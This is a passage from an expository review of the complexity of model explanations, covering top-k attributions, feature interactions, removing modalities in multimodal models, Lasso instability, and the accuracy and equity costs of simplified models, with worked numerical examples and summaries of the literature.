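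SEV measures the size of an explanation, and Sun and colleagues justify it by citing Miller's "seven plus or minus two". They did not test whether people better understand explanations with a lower SEV.

### Showing only the top features

A bank can also shorten an explanation without changing the model, by showing only the k features with the largest attributions. As with the word limit in LIME, the number of features in the model then has little effect on the explanation's length. If the bank always shows ten features, cutting the model from fifty features to twenty doesn't shorten the explanation.

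People also tend to give only the most relevant facts when they explain things to each other. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) includes this among the design principles it draws from philosophy and the social sciences. The principle comes from Tim Miller's survey of more than 250 papers (he is not the Miller who proposed the memory limit).

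How much a short list leaves out depends on the attributions. If we show only the largest contribution in the eight-feature model, the reader gets −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. The true score is 0.95, so the reader predicts the right outcome and is off by 0.35. If we do the same for the three-feature model, the reader gets −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7 and would wrongly expect a refusal. We would also have to pick the feature arbitrarily, since all three contributions are equal. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) makes the related point that even a top-k list is easy to read only if its scores are clearly different.

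A faithfulness score may not reflect the omission. For the eight-feature model, Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, computed over single features, is still exactly 1 after we delete the seven small attributions. This is because the seven true contributions are equal, and a constant difference does not affect a correlation.

We can also choose the smallest k that keeps the error within a tolerance, instead of fixing k. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* explains that effective complexity does this for the model's expected loss. We can do the same for the total contribution, but the tolerance then determines which of the two models has the shorter explanation. If the explanation may leave out up to 20% of the total, it needs one feature for the eight-feature model and three for the three-feature model. If it may leave out only 10%, it needs five and three, respectively.

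Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping features for inputs such as detailed health records. Grouping can shorten the list without changing the total. The lender with eight features could write "deposit: +1.6; everything else: +0.35", and the two lines would still add up to the right score. The applicant would see how much "everything else" adds to her score, but not what it contains.

The features with the largest attributions may also not be the ones that decide the outcome. Sun and colleagues took boosted trees trained on COMPAS and moved features to their reference values, in the order LIME or SHAP ranked them, until the prediction changed. This took about half of the seven features on average, while directly searching for the smallest set that changes the prediction (SEV⁻) needed only 1.13. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, warn that if a model is highly non-linear even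 near the input, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation.

Language models have a similar problem. Researchers often explain an output by listing the k words with the largest attention weights, which are numbers that control how much each word feeds into the next step of the calculation. *The Explanation Game* (2020) calls this a filter and notes that it may be unfaithful, because the words left off the list still had non-zero weights and could affect the output. The paper instead trains classifiers whose attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero, so the model itself selects the words and the explanation lists every word with a non-zero weight.

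### Choosing features for each case

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to other kinds of data. One neural network takes all the features of a case as input and selects which to use. The other features are set to zero, and another network makes the prediction from the selected ones. A simple case may need two features and a difficult one ten. The model can therefore use many inputs overall while each explanation stays short.

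The gates switched on about 10% of 45 features when predicting whether students would pass an online course, about 40% of 30 features when diagnosing breast cancer, and 60% of the words when judging the sentiment of short sentences averaging seven words. Accuracy on the breast cancer task was 78%, against 90% for an ordinary network. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations stop being sparse if all the features matter equally. The three-feature lender is an example, because the applicant would lose her approval if any feature were switched off.

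One of their tests comes close to testing the proposal to use fewer inputs. On one ten-week course, they first trained a gated model on all the features. They then cut the inputs to the features that the gates had switched on and trained the same design again. These are the results for predictions after four weeks, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for students who passed and for those who failed:

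| Method | Average number of active features | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates with a squared penalty | 13.3 | 77.0% |
| The same, after cutting the inputs | 6.0 | 74.3% |
| Gates with a strong Lasso-type penalty, all inputs kept | 2.2 | 74.8% |

Cutting the inputs shortened the explanations from about 13 features to 6 but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. A stronger penalty on the gates shortened them to about two features with all the inputs still available, and its accuracy was slightly higher. For predictions after six weeks, cutting the inputs reduced balanced accuracy much more, from 92.7% to 78.8%. These results come from one course, so the numbers may not carry over to other data.

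Swamy and colleagues say that their models allow statements of the form "X because and only because" of the active categories. This is too strong, since the network that sets the gates takes every feature as input. A change in an inactive feature could open or close a gate and change the prediction. The list of active features includes everything the predicting network received, but it doesn't explain why the network received those features.

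The list also leaves out how the predicting network combines the features. Swamy and colleagues argue that this network is acceptable as a black box because the explanation is about which features it uses. Knowing the features is enough for some purposes, but the network can combine six features in complicated ways.

### Interactions between features

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a third lender has a reference score of −1.2 and adds 1.5 points only for applicants who have all three of a steady job, a deposit and a guarantor. These applicants score 0.3, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5.

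This is the same attribution as for the additive three-feature model, so the count and the entropy are the same too. SEV⁺ is again 3 and SEV⁻ is again 1. None of these measures distinguishes the two models, even though losing the guarantor lowers this applicant's score by 1.5 points here and would lower it by only 0.5 in the additive model.

The eight-feature model has a longer list, but a reader can add up its numbers to get the correct score for all 256 combinations of reference and applicant values. Adding up the three numbers from the lender with the interaction gives the correct score for only two of the eight combinations, the reference and the applicant. In this sense, three interacting features can need more explaining than eight additive ones.

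This interaction is easy to put into a sentence, but others are not. If three features have four bands each and interact freely, a full description takes a table of 64 scores. Eight additive features with four bands each need only 25 numbers: one starting score plus three adjustments per feature.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists this among the common mistakes in interpreting models, noting that neither LIME nor Shapley values separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) illustrates it with the function

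x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄

Here x₁ acts only on its own, x₂ and x₄ act only through interactions, and x₃ does both. If all four features equal 1, the output is 1. Measured from a reference where all four are 0, the explanation looks like this:

| Feature | Shapley value | Change in output if this feature alone goes back to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1.00 | −1 |
| x₂ | −0.17 | +1 |
| x₃ | 0.83 | 0 |
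| x₄ | −0.67 | +2 |

A list of the top three features would leave out x₂, although resetting it changes the output as much as resetting x₁. The list would include x₃, even though resetting x₃ alone does not change the output.

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) proposes grouping features that interact strongly and giving each group a single number. A penalty on the number of interactions prevents the useless solution of putting every feature in one group. For the function above, x₁ would get 1 and the group of x₂, x₃ and x₄ would get 0, because their effects cancel out. This explanation is correct and has only two parts, but a reader could easily take the 0 to mean that those three features don't matter.

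A feature count does not capture interactions, so Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) measure three aspects of a model separately in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*. They split the model's output into an average, a curve for each feature's own effect, and a remainder containing all the interactions.

To find the number of features used, an algorithm replaces each feature's value with one from another case and counts the feature if any prediction changes. Interaction strength is the squared error from predicting the model's output with only the average and the curves, divided by the squared error from predicting it with only the average. It is 0 if there are no interactions. Main-effect complexity is the average number of parameters needed to draw each curve with straight segments, giving more weight to features with larger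 effects. It is 1 if every curve is a straight line.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to models of the Abalone dataset, which has eight features for predicting the age of a shellfish:

| Model | Features used | Interaction strength | Main-effect complexity | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 3 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
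| Linear model | 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Random forest | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The decision tree uses three features and the linear model uses eight, but the linear model has straight-line effects, no interactions and a lower error. Similarly, for data on 4,870 white wines, a tree with four features had an interaction strength of 0.2, while a support vector machine with eleven features had no interactions. Their average errors were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.58 points on a ten-point quality scale. But a model can use few features and have no interactions, like the boosted additive model of the Abalone data, which uses four features.

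Molnar and colleagues note that these measures ignore the form of the model, so a short decision tree can get a high score even though a person could follow it easily. The measures also combine all interactions into one number, whether they involve two features or ten. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the interactions instead. It also counts the features whose effect changes direction, such as blood pressure, which is dangerous when too low or too high.

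Interactions are also the best argument for using fewer features. Molnar and colleagues point out that a complete breakdown of a model with d features has 2ᵈ − 1 components, one for every possible combination of features. Going from eight features to three reduces the number of components that can matter from 255 to seven if all the features may interact, but only from eight to three if the model is additive.

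## Does removing a whole modality make explanations simpler?

Removing a modality removes many features, so it lowers the maximum length of an explanation far more than removing one feature does. If the bank stops using covering letters, several hundred words can no longer appear in any explanation. How much shorter explanations actually become depends on how the model combines its modalities. A designer can also shorten explanations while keeping every modality.

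### What a second modality adds

Suppose a model takes a caption of 12 words and an image, which we divide into 49 patches (seven rows of seven). An attribution then covers 61 units, where a unit is a word or a patch. Units can also interact, and n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| | Caption and image | Caption only | Image only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 61 | 12 | 49 |
| Pairs of words | 66 | 66 | 0 |
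| Pairs of patches | 1,176 | 0 | 1,176 |
| Pairs of a word and a patch | 588 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 1,830 | 66 | 1,176 |
| Maximum entropy of an attribution | 4.11 | 2.48 | 3.89 |

Removing the image eliminates 80% of the units and 96% of the pairs, compared with only 20% of the units and 36% of the pairs when the caption is removed.

A given model may use few of these possible interactions, but a method that looks for them still has to search the whole set, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) explain CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. With 196 patches and 30 pieces of text, there are 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 cross the two modalities. To keep the calculation manageable, they suggest estimating only the cross-modal pairs,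 or only the pairs among the 72 patches and pieces of text with the largest attributions. *MultiSHAP* (2025) estimates one number for every combination of a patch and a word, which would mean 588 numbers for our caption and image.

Words and patches are also different kinds of unit, because a reader can take in a list of words but has to see a patch in its place in the picture. Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023) reviewed 29 studies of models that recognise emotions and similar states in *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, and noted that some kinds of input are easier to understand than others. Most people can interpret a highlighted part of a face, but it takes an expert to interpret a highlighted part of a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound. Removing the audio from such a model could therefore help a layperson more than the drop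 in the number of units suggests.

Attributions are hard to compare across modalities because their size depends on how finely we divide each input. Suppose the image adds 9.8 points to a score, spread evenly over its 49 patches, and the caption adds 6 points, spread evenly over its 12 words. Each patch gets 0.2 points and each word gets 0.5, so a list of the top ten units contains only words, even though the image contributed more. If we divide the image into seven strips instead, each strip gets 1.4 points and the strips take the first seven places. Attributions also depend on what replaces a hidden word or patch, and deleting a word is not obviously equivalent to painting a patch grey.

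Explanations that include interactions are longer, but they can make a model easier to predict. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, asked people to predict a model's outputs from explanations alone. One group saw how important each word and image region was, and another also saw which words interacted with which regions. For a model that answers questions about images, seeing the interactions raised accuracy from 55% to 65%. The gains were smaller for film genres (from 50% to 54%) and for emotions in video clips (from 72% to 77%). Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence against the idea that shorter explanations are always easier to use.

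### Testing for cross-modal interactions

A model has no cross-modal interactions if its score is the sum of a part that depends only on the text t and a part that depends only on the image v:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

The model can still combine words with words, or patches with patches, in complicated ways. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test how much a model's accuracy depends on anything beyond such a sum. They call the method an empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP:

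1. Take N test cases, each with a text and an image.
2. Run the model on every text with every image, including pairs that do not belong together. This takes N² runs, or 250,000 for 500 cases.
3. Calculate each text's average score over all the images, each image's average score over all the texts, and the average of all N² scores.
4. For each original case, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the overall average.
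5. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with that of the model.

Hessel and Lee prove that the new scores are the closest additive approximation to the model over the N² pairs, in squared error. Two made-up models illustrate what the projection does. One checks whether a caption matches a photo. The other predicts a post's popularity, starting from 1 point and adding 1 for a caption about a dog and 1 for a photo of a dog.

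| Caption | Photo | Matching score | After projection | Popularity score | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Dog | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | Cat | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | Dog | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | Cat | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The projection leaves the popularity model unchanged but makes the matching model useless, because neither the caption nor the photo alone contains any information about whether the two match.

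Real models show both patterns. Hessel and Lee applied the projection to LXMERT, a neural network that answers questions about images, using two sets of questions designed to require both modalities. The projection reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. They also applied it to the best of several models for each of seven tasks that use posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. It made almost no difference on six of the tasks. On the seventh, about how visual a tweet is, it reduced the F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases) from 53.4 to 51.0.

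The test can also show when a model's higher accuracy does not come from interactions between text and image. In one of the Twitter tasks, judging sentiment, a model capable of such interactions reached 80.9% accuracy and a linear model reached 76.1%. The better model's projection, which excludes those interactions, still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage came from something else, such as better use of each modality separately.

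An EMAP result holds for one model on one dataset, and the accuracy comparison is an average over cases. For a local explanation, we can compare the model's score on a single case with the projected score for that case. On the six tasks where accuracy barely changed, the model and its projection usually gave the same label in more than 95% of cases, about as often as two copies of a model trained from different random starting points.

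More recent work measures interactions as a share of the model's output. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, object that earlier measures depend on the model's performance, require labelled data and handle only two modalities. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, adapted their measure, InterSHAP, to models that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from microscope slides and gene activity. They ran each model with both inputs, with each input alone and with neither, replacing a missing input with its average over the dataset. The interaction for one patient is

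½ × (both − slide alone − genes alone + neither)

which is zero if the model is additive. In four model designs, interactions made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the total magnitude of the contributions. Even a design that multiplies the two inputs together had a share of only 3.7%.

Such measurements depend on how one hides an input. When Swift and colleagues replaced missing inputs with zeros instead of averages, the share in one design rose from 3.0% to 12.1%. Shares are low on other datasets too. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a training method meant to encourage interactions raised the share from 5.8% to 7.3% on a humour dataset and from 1.3% to 2.5% on hospital records.

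If a model is additive across its modalities, none of the 588 pairs of a word and a patch interact. The caption's attributions then don't depend on the image, and Swift and colleagues conclude that an explanation of one modality is valid by itself. We could show the caption's 12 words and put the image on one line, "image: +9.8". Removing the image from the model would save that line but would not make the explanation of the caption any simpler.

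If a model depends heavily on cross-modal interactions, removing the image eliminates a complicated part of the explanation, but the model usually needs those interactions to perform well. Hessel and Lee cite text-only models that answer 44% and 41% of the two sets of image questions correctly, compared with 70% and 60% for LXMERT. If a model relies on interactions that don't improve its accuracy, a designer could remove them without making it less accurate.

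### Evidence from removing a modality

Removing a modality can reduce accuracy even if the model has no cross-modal interactions at all. Hessel and Lee trained linear models, which are additive, on both modalities and on each one alone. These are six of their seven tasks, with scores out of 100:

| Task | Measure | Text and image | Text only | Image only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of an Instagram post | AUC | 90.4 | 89.9 | 73.6 |
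| Overlap in meaning between an Instagram image and its caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.2 | 61.0 |
| How visual a tweet is | F1 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| Popularity on Reddit | Accuracy | 63.7 | 61.1 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets, about 600 posts | AUC | 75.6 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets, about 4,000 posts | Accuracy | 76.1 | 73.1 | 67.2 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the two Instagram tasks, a designer could remove the image with almost no loss in AUC and get explanations that use only text. Removing the image lowers AUC by 13.7 points for the task about how visual a tweet is. The two sentiment tasks differ in which modality matters more, so a designer has to test the effect of removing each one on the data in question.

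Medical models tend to benefit from several modalities. All four of Swift and colleagues' designs predicted survival better than models given only slides or only gene activity, even though the interactions were small. *MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier hospital system, HAIM, whose average AUC was 6% to 33% higher with several modalities than with one. Removing one of four modalities would probably lower AUC by less, since three would remain.

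Comparisons between published systems are a poor guide to how much performance a model loses when a modality is removed. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) presents CaMCheX, a model that combines chest X-rays with the reason for the examination and the patient's vital signs. The paper reports a 20.4% improvement over earlier work on one benchmark in mean average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks cases. But CaMCheX also processes frontal and side views separately and uses extra training images, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the clinical information.

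No published study appears to measure the complexity of explanations before and after removing a modality. The experiments on complexity in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, vary other things, such as the number of features in a model, the level of detail, or whether the explanation uses text or pictures. The counts for the caption and the image therefore show only how much simpler explanations could become. A direct test would be to train the same kind of model with and without the image, explain the same cases with the same method, and check how well people predict each model's outputs.

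### Keeping every modality and organising the explanation

LEMON, from Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, extends LIME to several modalities. It fits a single linear surrogate to all of them at once. The surrogate gives every unit j a coefficient βⱼ, and LEMON chooses the coefficients that minimise

error + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ Σⱼ|βⱼ|

The error term works as in LIME. In the middle term, ‖βₘ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients for modality m. This penalty can push all of a modality's coefficients to zero together. The last term is the Lasso penalty on individual coefficients. The number λ sets the strength of the penalties, and ρ divides it between them. The weights τₘ correct for the number of units in each modality, so that an image has no advantage from having more pieces than a caption.

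The resulting explanation has two levels. The top level gives each modality's share, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients divided by the total for all modalities. The lower level shows the words and image regions with non-zero coefficients.

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with two other methods on questions about images. DIME separates the contributions of each modality from their interactions, and MM-SHAP uses Shapley values. Here faithfulness measures how far the model's score falls as units disappear in order of importance, and consistency is the rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same output:

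| Model explained | Method | Units in the explanation | Faithfulness | Consistency | Model runs | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | DIME | 21.6 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 180,900 | 61 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 25.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96,000 | 10 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 20.0 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2,700 | 8 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 29.0 | 1.41 | 0.55 | 263,600 | 43 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 25.5 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 103,600 | 31 |
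| LXMERT | LEMON | 19.6 | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5,100 | 21 |

LEMON's explanations were the shortest on average for both models, and it needed much less computation. Its faithfulness was close to DIME's, but for CLIP the faithfulness scores varied so much between questions (standard deviation of about 2.8 for LEMON) that the differences between methods mean little.

The method's weakness is that its explanations can differ between runs. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of hidden units and to the surrogate's instability when units are correlated. If two neighbouring patches show parts of the same tooth, either can stand in for the other, so the penalty may keep one patch in one run and its neighbour in the next. Qin and colleagues propose repeating the procedure and reporting the median shares.

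They also applied LEMON to a version of CaMCheX that uses one X-ray, the clinical text and the vital signs. Across 24 findings, the average shares were 68% for the image, 26% for the text and 6% for the vital signs. The image's share was higher for fluid around the lungs (83%) than for partial lung collapse (63%), based on five cases of each. The eight image regions with the largest positive coefficients covered a median of 97% of the area that radiologists had marked as evidence.

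In one case, the model gave a 98% probability of edema, a build-up of fluid, and nearly all the weight on the text fell on the word "edema" in the clinical notes. A doctor who sees this can tell that the model may be repeating the suspicion that led to the X-ray. Removing the text would prevent this, but it would also remove information that is useful in other cases.

A share of 6% describes only the surrogate's coefficients, so removing the vital signs would not necessarily reduce the model's accuracy by 6%. Like LIME, LEMON does not separate out interactions, so its explanation for the matching model above would not show that the caption and the photo matter only in combination.

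MultiModN processes one modality at a time. It starts with a list of numbers called the state, which each modality updates in turn. The model can make a prediction after every update, so a user can watch the probability of a diagnosis change as the model processes, for example, the X-ray and then the chart data. With four modalities, the explanation has five probabilities, including the one before any modality is added. The model can also skip a modality that is missing for one patient, so it doesn't have to be removed for all patients.

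Swamy and colleagues tested MultiModN on ten tasks with data from hospitals, online courses and weather stations. It performed as well as a model that combines all the modalities at once. For two heart-related diagnoses in 921 patients, written notes were the most important of four modalities.

The steps are easy to follow, but when modalities interact, each step's size depends on the order of the modalities, as it does within a Shapley calculation. In a sequential version of the matching model, whichever modality came second would get all the credit. Shapley values average over the orders, but the published version of MultiModN uses a fixed order, so users see the result for only that order. MultiModN also measures each modality's importance by running it alone, which would give both modalities in this example a score of zero.

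*Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020) separates the effects of interactions between modalities from those of each modality alone. For speech, video and text, the model has seven components: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three together. It weights these components separately for each clip. It rated the sentiment of video clips correctly on a seven-point scale 51.6% of the time, against 51.8% for a comparable model without this structure.

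For our caption and image, an explanation of this kind would have three entries, one each for the caption, the image and their combination. That is shorter than the attribution over 12 words left after removing the image, but it does not identify which words or patches mattered.

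## What else changes when inputs are removed?

When a designer drops an input and retrains the model, the remaining inputs partly replace it. Their weights change, sometimes in sign, and predictions can get worse, more so for some people than for others. The new explanation may be shorter but still misleading about the case. How well people understand it also depends on which inputs are left.

### A coefficient that changes sign

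Suppose that this made-up model describes house prices, in tens of thousands of dollars above or below the average, with both features standardised:

price = −0.5 × bedrooms + 1 × floor area

The coefficient for bedrooms is negative because, in a house of a given size, more bedrooms mean smaller rooms. Large houses also tend to have more bedrooms, so suppose that the two features have a correlation of 0.8. We can then split floor area into a part that follows the number of bedrooms and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with it:

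floor area = 0.8 × bedrooms + u

Substituting this into the model gives

price = (−0.5 + 0.8 × 1) × bedrooms + u = 0.3 × bedrooms + u

If we drop floor area and refit the model, u becomes part of the error and the coefficient for bedrooms becomes +0.3. The smaller model is easier to read, but it implies that bedrooms have the opposite effect. For a house one standard deviation above average in bedrooms, the attribution changes from −5,000 dollars to +3,000.

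Each attribution is faithful to its own model, but they suit different purposes. Someone guessing a price from the number of bedrooms alone should use +0.3, because extra bedrooms usually come with extra space. An owner considering splitting a large bedroom in two needs −0.5, because that adds a bedroom but no floor area.

In a linear model with two standardised features, dropping the one with coefficient b₂ changes the other's coefficient from b₁ to b₁ + r × b₂, where r is the correlation between the features. In Bertsimas and colleagues' model of children's ages, dropping height would change the coefficient for weight from −0.94 to about +0.97. Readers who thought the minus sign looked wrong would probably prefer the model without height.

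An algorithm that could keep only one feature of the houses would choose floor area, which alone accounts for 80% of the price variation that the two features explain together. Bedrooms alone account for 20%. But designers also drop features for other reasons, such as cost or privacy, and sometimes they never had the feature. Ho explains in *Essays on Machine Learning in Applied Microeconomics* that economists' estimates of what buyers pay for each attribute of a house are biased when correlated attributes are missing. Text and images can supply some of the missing attributes, so removing those inputs to simplify a model could bring the bias back.

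### Chance in the choice of features

Floor area was clearly the better predictor, but often two correlated features are about equally good. Suppose a bank has credit scores from two agencies, both noisy measurements of the same underlying creditworthiness. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that in such a case the Lasso tends to select one or the other with equal probability. Once one score is in the model, the other adds little information, so the next feature the Lasso adds is not the second score.

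Removing inputs with the Lasso can make the least important feature look like the most important. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) gives an example with two equally relevant, highly correlated features and a less relevant third. As the dataset grows, the Lasso selects each of the correlated features in about half of the random subsamples, and the third in nearly all of them.

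Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, measure how consistently a method selects the same features across subsamples. If p features are available and the method selects k of them on average, its stability is

1 − (average variance of selection) / (k/p × (1 − k/p))

Here each feature counts as 1 in a subsample where the method selects it and 0 otherwise, and the variance is averaged over all p features. A method that always selects the same features scores 1, and one that selects at random scores about 0. If the bank has ten features, and the Lasso always selects one or other of the two credit scores plus the same third feature, the stability is about 0.69.

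Nouraie and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 features and 100 observations. The features formed five groups, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.99 within a group, and only one feature per group affected the outcome. The ordinary Lasso had the lowest median stability of the five methods in their main comparison. Their own method ranks the features by predictive power, allowing for correlations, and then multiplies the penalty on the feature ranked r by 1 − 1/r, so the top feature has no penalty and the second has half the usual penalty. Their method raised median stability to 0.75 and identified the relevant features more accurately. One older variant was even more stable but very poor at finding the relevant features, so a method can consistently select the wrong ones.

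Local explanations can have the same problem, because LIME uses the Lasso to choose which features to show. In a small experiment in *S-LIME* (2021), two features had similar importance, and about 20% of Lasso runs on 1,000 data points selected them in the reverse order. An explanation that showed only one of them would name a different feature in those runs. More data can fix this when one feature is slightly better, but not when the two are equally good.

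A short list of inputs also doesn't show which others were nearly selected. *Random lasso* (2011) gives the example of genes in one biological pathway, which may all contribute to a process even though the Lasso usually selects only one. A reader may conclude that the other genes don't matter. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) points out that the Lasso returns a single set of features and gives no direct way to assess how uncertain that choice is.

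Models with similar accuracy can give different evidence of discrimination. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature, on the COMPAS data about reoffending. One GAM showed almost no effect of race, while another, only slightly less accurate, showed a strong one.

The model that showed almost no effect of race or sex came from an algorithm that updates the most useful feature at each step, so it concentrates on a few features. A version that cycles through all the features produced a model with clear effects of both. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model may carry racial bias through correlated features such as postcode. An applicant would then get a short explanation that doesn't mention race, even though the same bias affects the score.

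### Efficiency and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a simplified model is never the best available compromise between accuracy and equity. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the top fraction. Each applicant has a true value f, such as the probability of repaying a loan. Efficiency is the average f of the accepted applicants, and equity is the share of them who belong to a disadvantaged group, D. The assumptions are:

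- Applicants with the same features have the same f, whichever group they belong to.
- Group D is less common at higher values of f. More precisely, the ratio of advantaged applicants (group A) to D applicants rises with f.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants don't have the same average f by coincidence.
- A simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average f, and at least one cell mixes applicants with different values of f.

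The following numbers, for 1,000 loan applicants, are adapted from their example:

| Steady job | Deposit | Group A | Group D | Chance of repaying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 10 | 100% |
| Yes | No | 90 | 40 | Almost 0 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 90 | Almost 0 |
| No | No | 10 | 360 | Almost 0 |

If the lender has money for 370 loans, the outcome depends on how it ranks the applicants:

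| Ranking | Loans repaid | Loans to group D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By job only | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| By job only, but with D applicants who have both a job and a deposit first | 74.2% | 10.6% |
| By job and group | 80.0% | 0% |
| By job and deposit | 100% | 2.7% |

A lender that ignores deposits can't tell the ten D applicants with both a job and a deposit from everyone else with a job. Ranking those ten first improves both efficiency and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple model has an alternative like this, at least as good on both measures at every acceptance rate and strictly better on both at some rate. The gain is small when the lender makes 370 loans but large when it makes ten, because the new ranking then gives every loan to a D applicant who will repay.

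Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates an incentive to use group membership. Among applicants with a job, 80% of group A would repay but only 20% of group D. A lender that sees only the job can therefore raise repayment from 74% to 80% by lending only to group A. A lender that also sees the deposit gains nothing from knowing the group. They compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

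The theorem doesn't imply that using all the features is fairer. In the table, ranking by job and deposit gives group D 2.7% of the loans, while ranking by job alone gives it 10%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point about their own example. The alternative that improves both measures here uses group membership, which a lender may not be allowed to consider. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that in many settings the groups could instead be based on geography or schooling, which decision-makers often take into account already.

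### Simple models that are just as accurate

We can't tell from the theorem how much accuracy a simple model loses in practice. Cynthia Rudin has long argued that the loss is often very small. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she writes that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting who will reoffend.

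Rudin's explanation is that noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so modellers restrict themselves to simpler ones, and many of these turn out to be about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones closely, so a large enough set of good models probably includes some simple ones. The same abundance helps explain why the Lasso's choice of inputs is unstable. If many models with few inputs fit about equally well, small changes in the data can decide which one it selects.

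Rudin's own experience fits this account. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, and the simpler model let power engineers spot problems in the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single sparse decision tree with a depth of about five can often match boosted trees on tabular data. Explaining a prediction from such a tree takes only about five conditions.

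Rudin says the argument doesn't apply in the same way to images and language, where the right answer is nearly always determined by the input. Rudin also counts generalised additive models (GAMs) and carefully optimised trees as simple, and considers plain linear models too simple for many problems. For example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't capture.

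Similar accuracy overall is also compatible with a large loss for a small group. Chang and colleagues tested this by removing race or sex from their GAM and retraining it. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the predicted probabilities are further from what happened:

| Data and feature removed | Increase in loss, everyone | Increase in loss, one group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | 0.10% | 6.08% for 31 Asian defendants |
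| COMPAS, sex | 0.23% | 0.99% for 1,175 women |
| Adult, race | 0.15% | 5.61% for 311 Native Americans |
| Adult, sex | 2.34% | 5.78% for 10,771 women |

The result for women in the Adult income data is the most convincing because the group is large. Men's loss rose by 1.54%, and women's rose by nearly four times as much. We can learn little from the smallest groups. For example, removing sex from the COMPAS model reduced the loss for Native Americans by 5.32%, but there were only eleven of them.

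### Features that people understand

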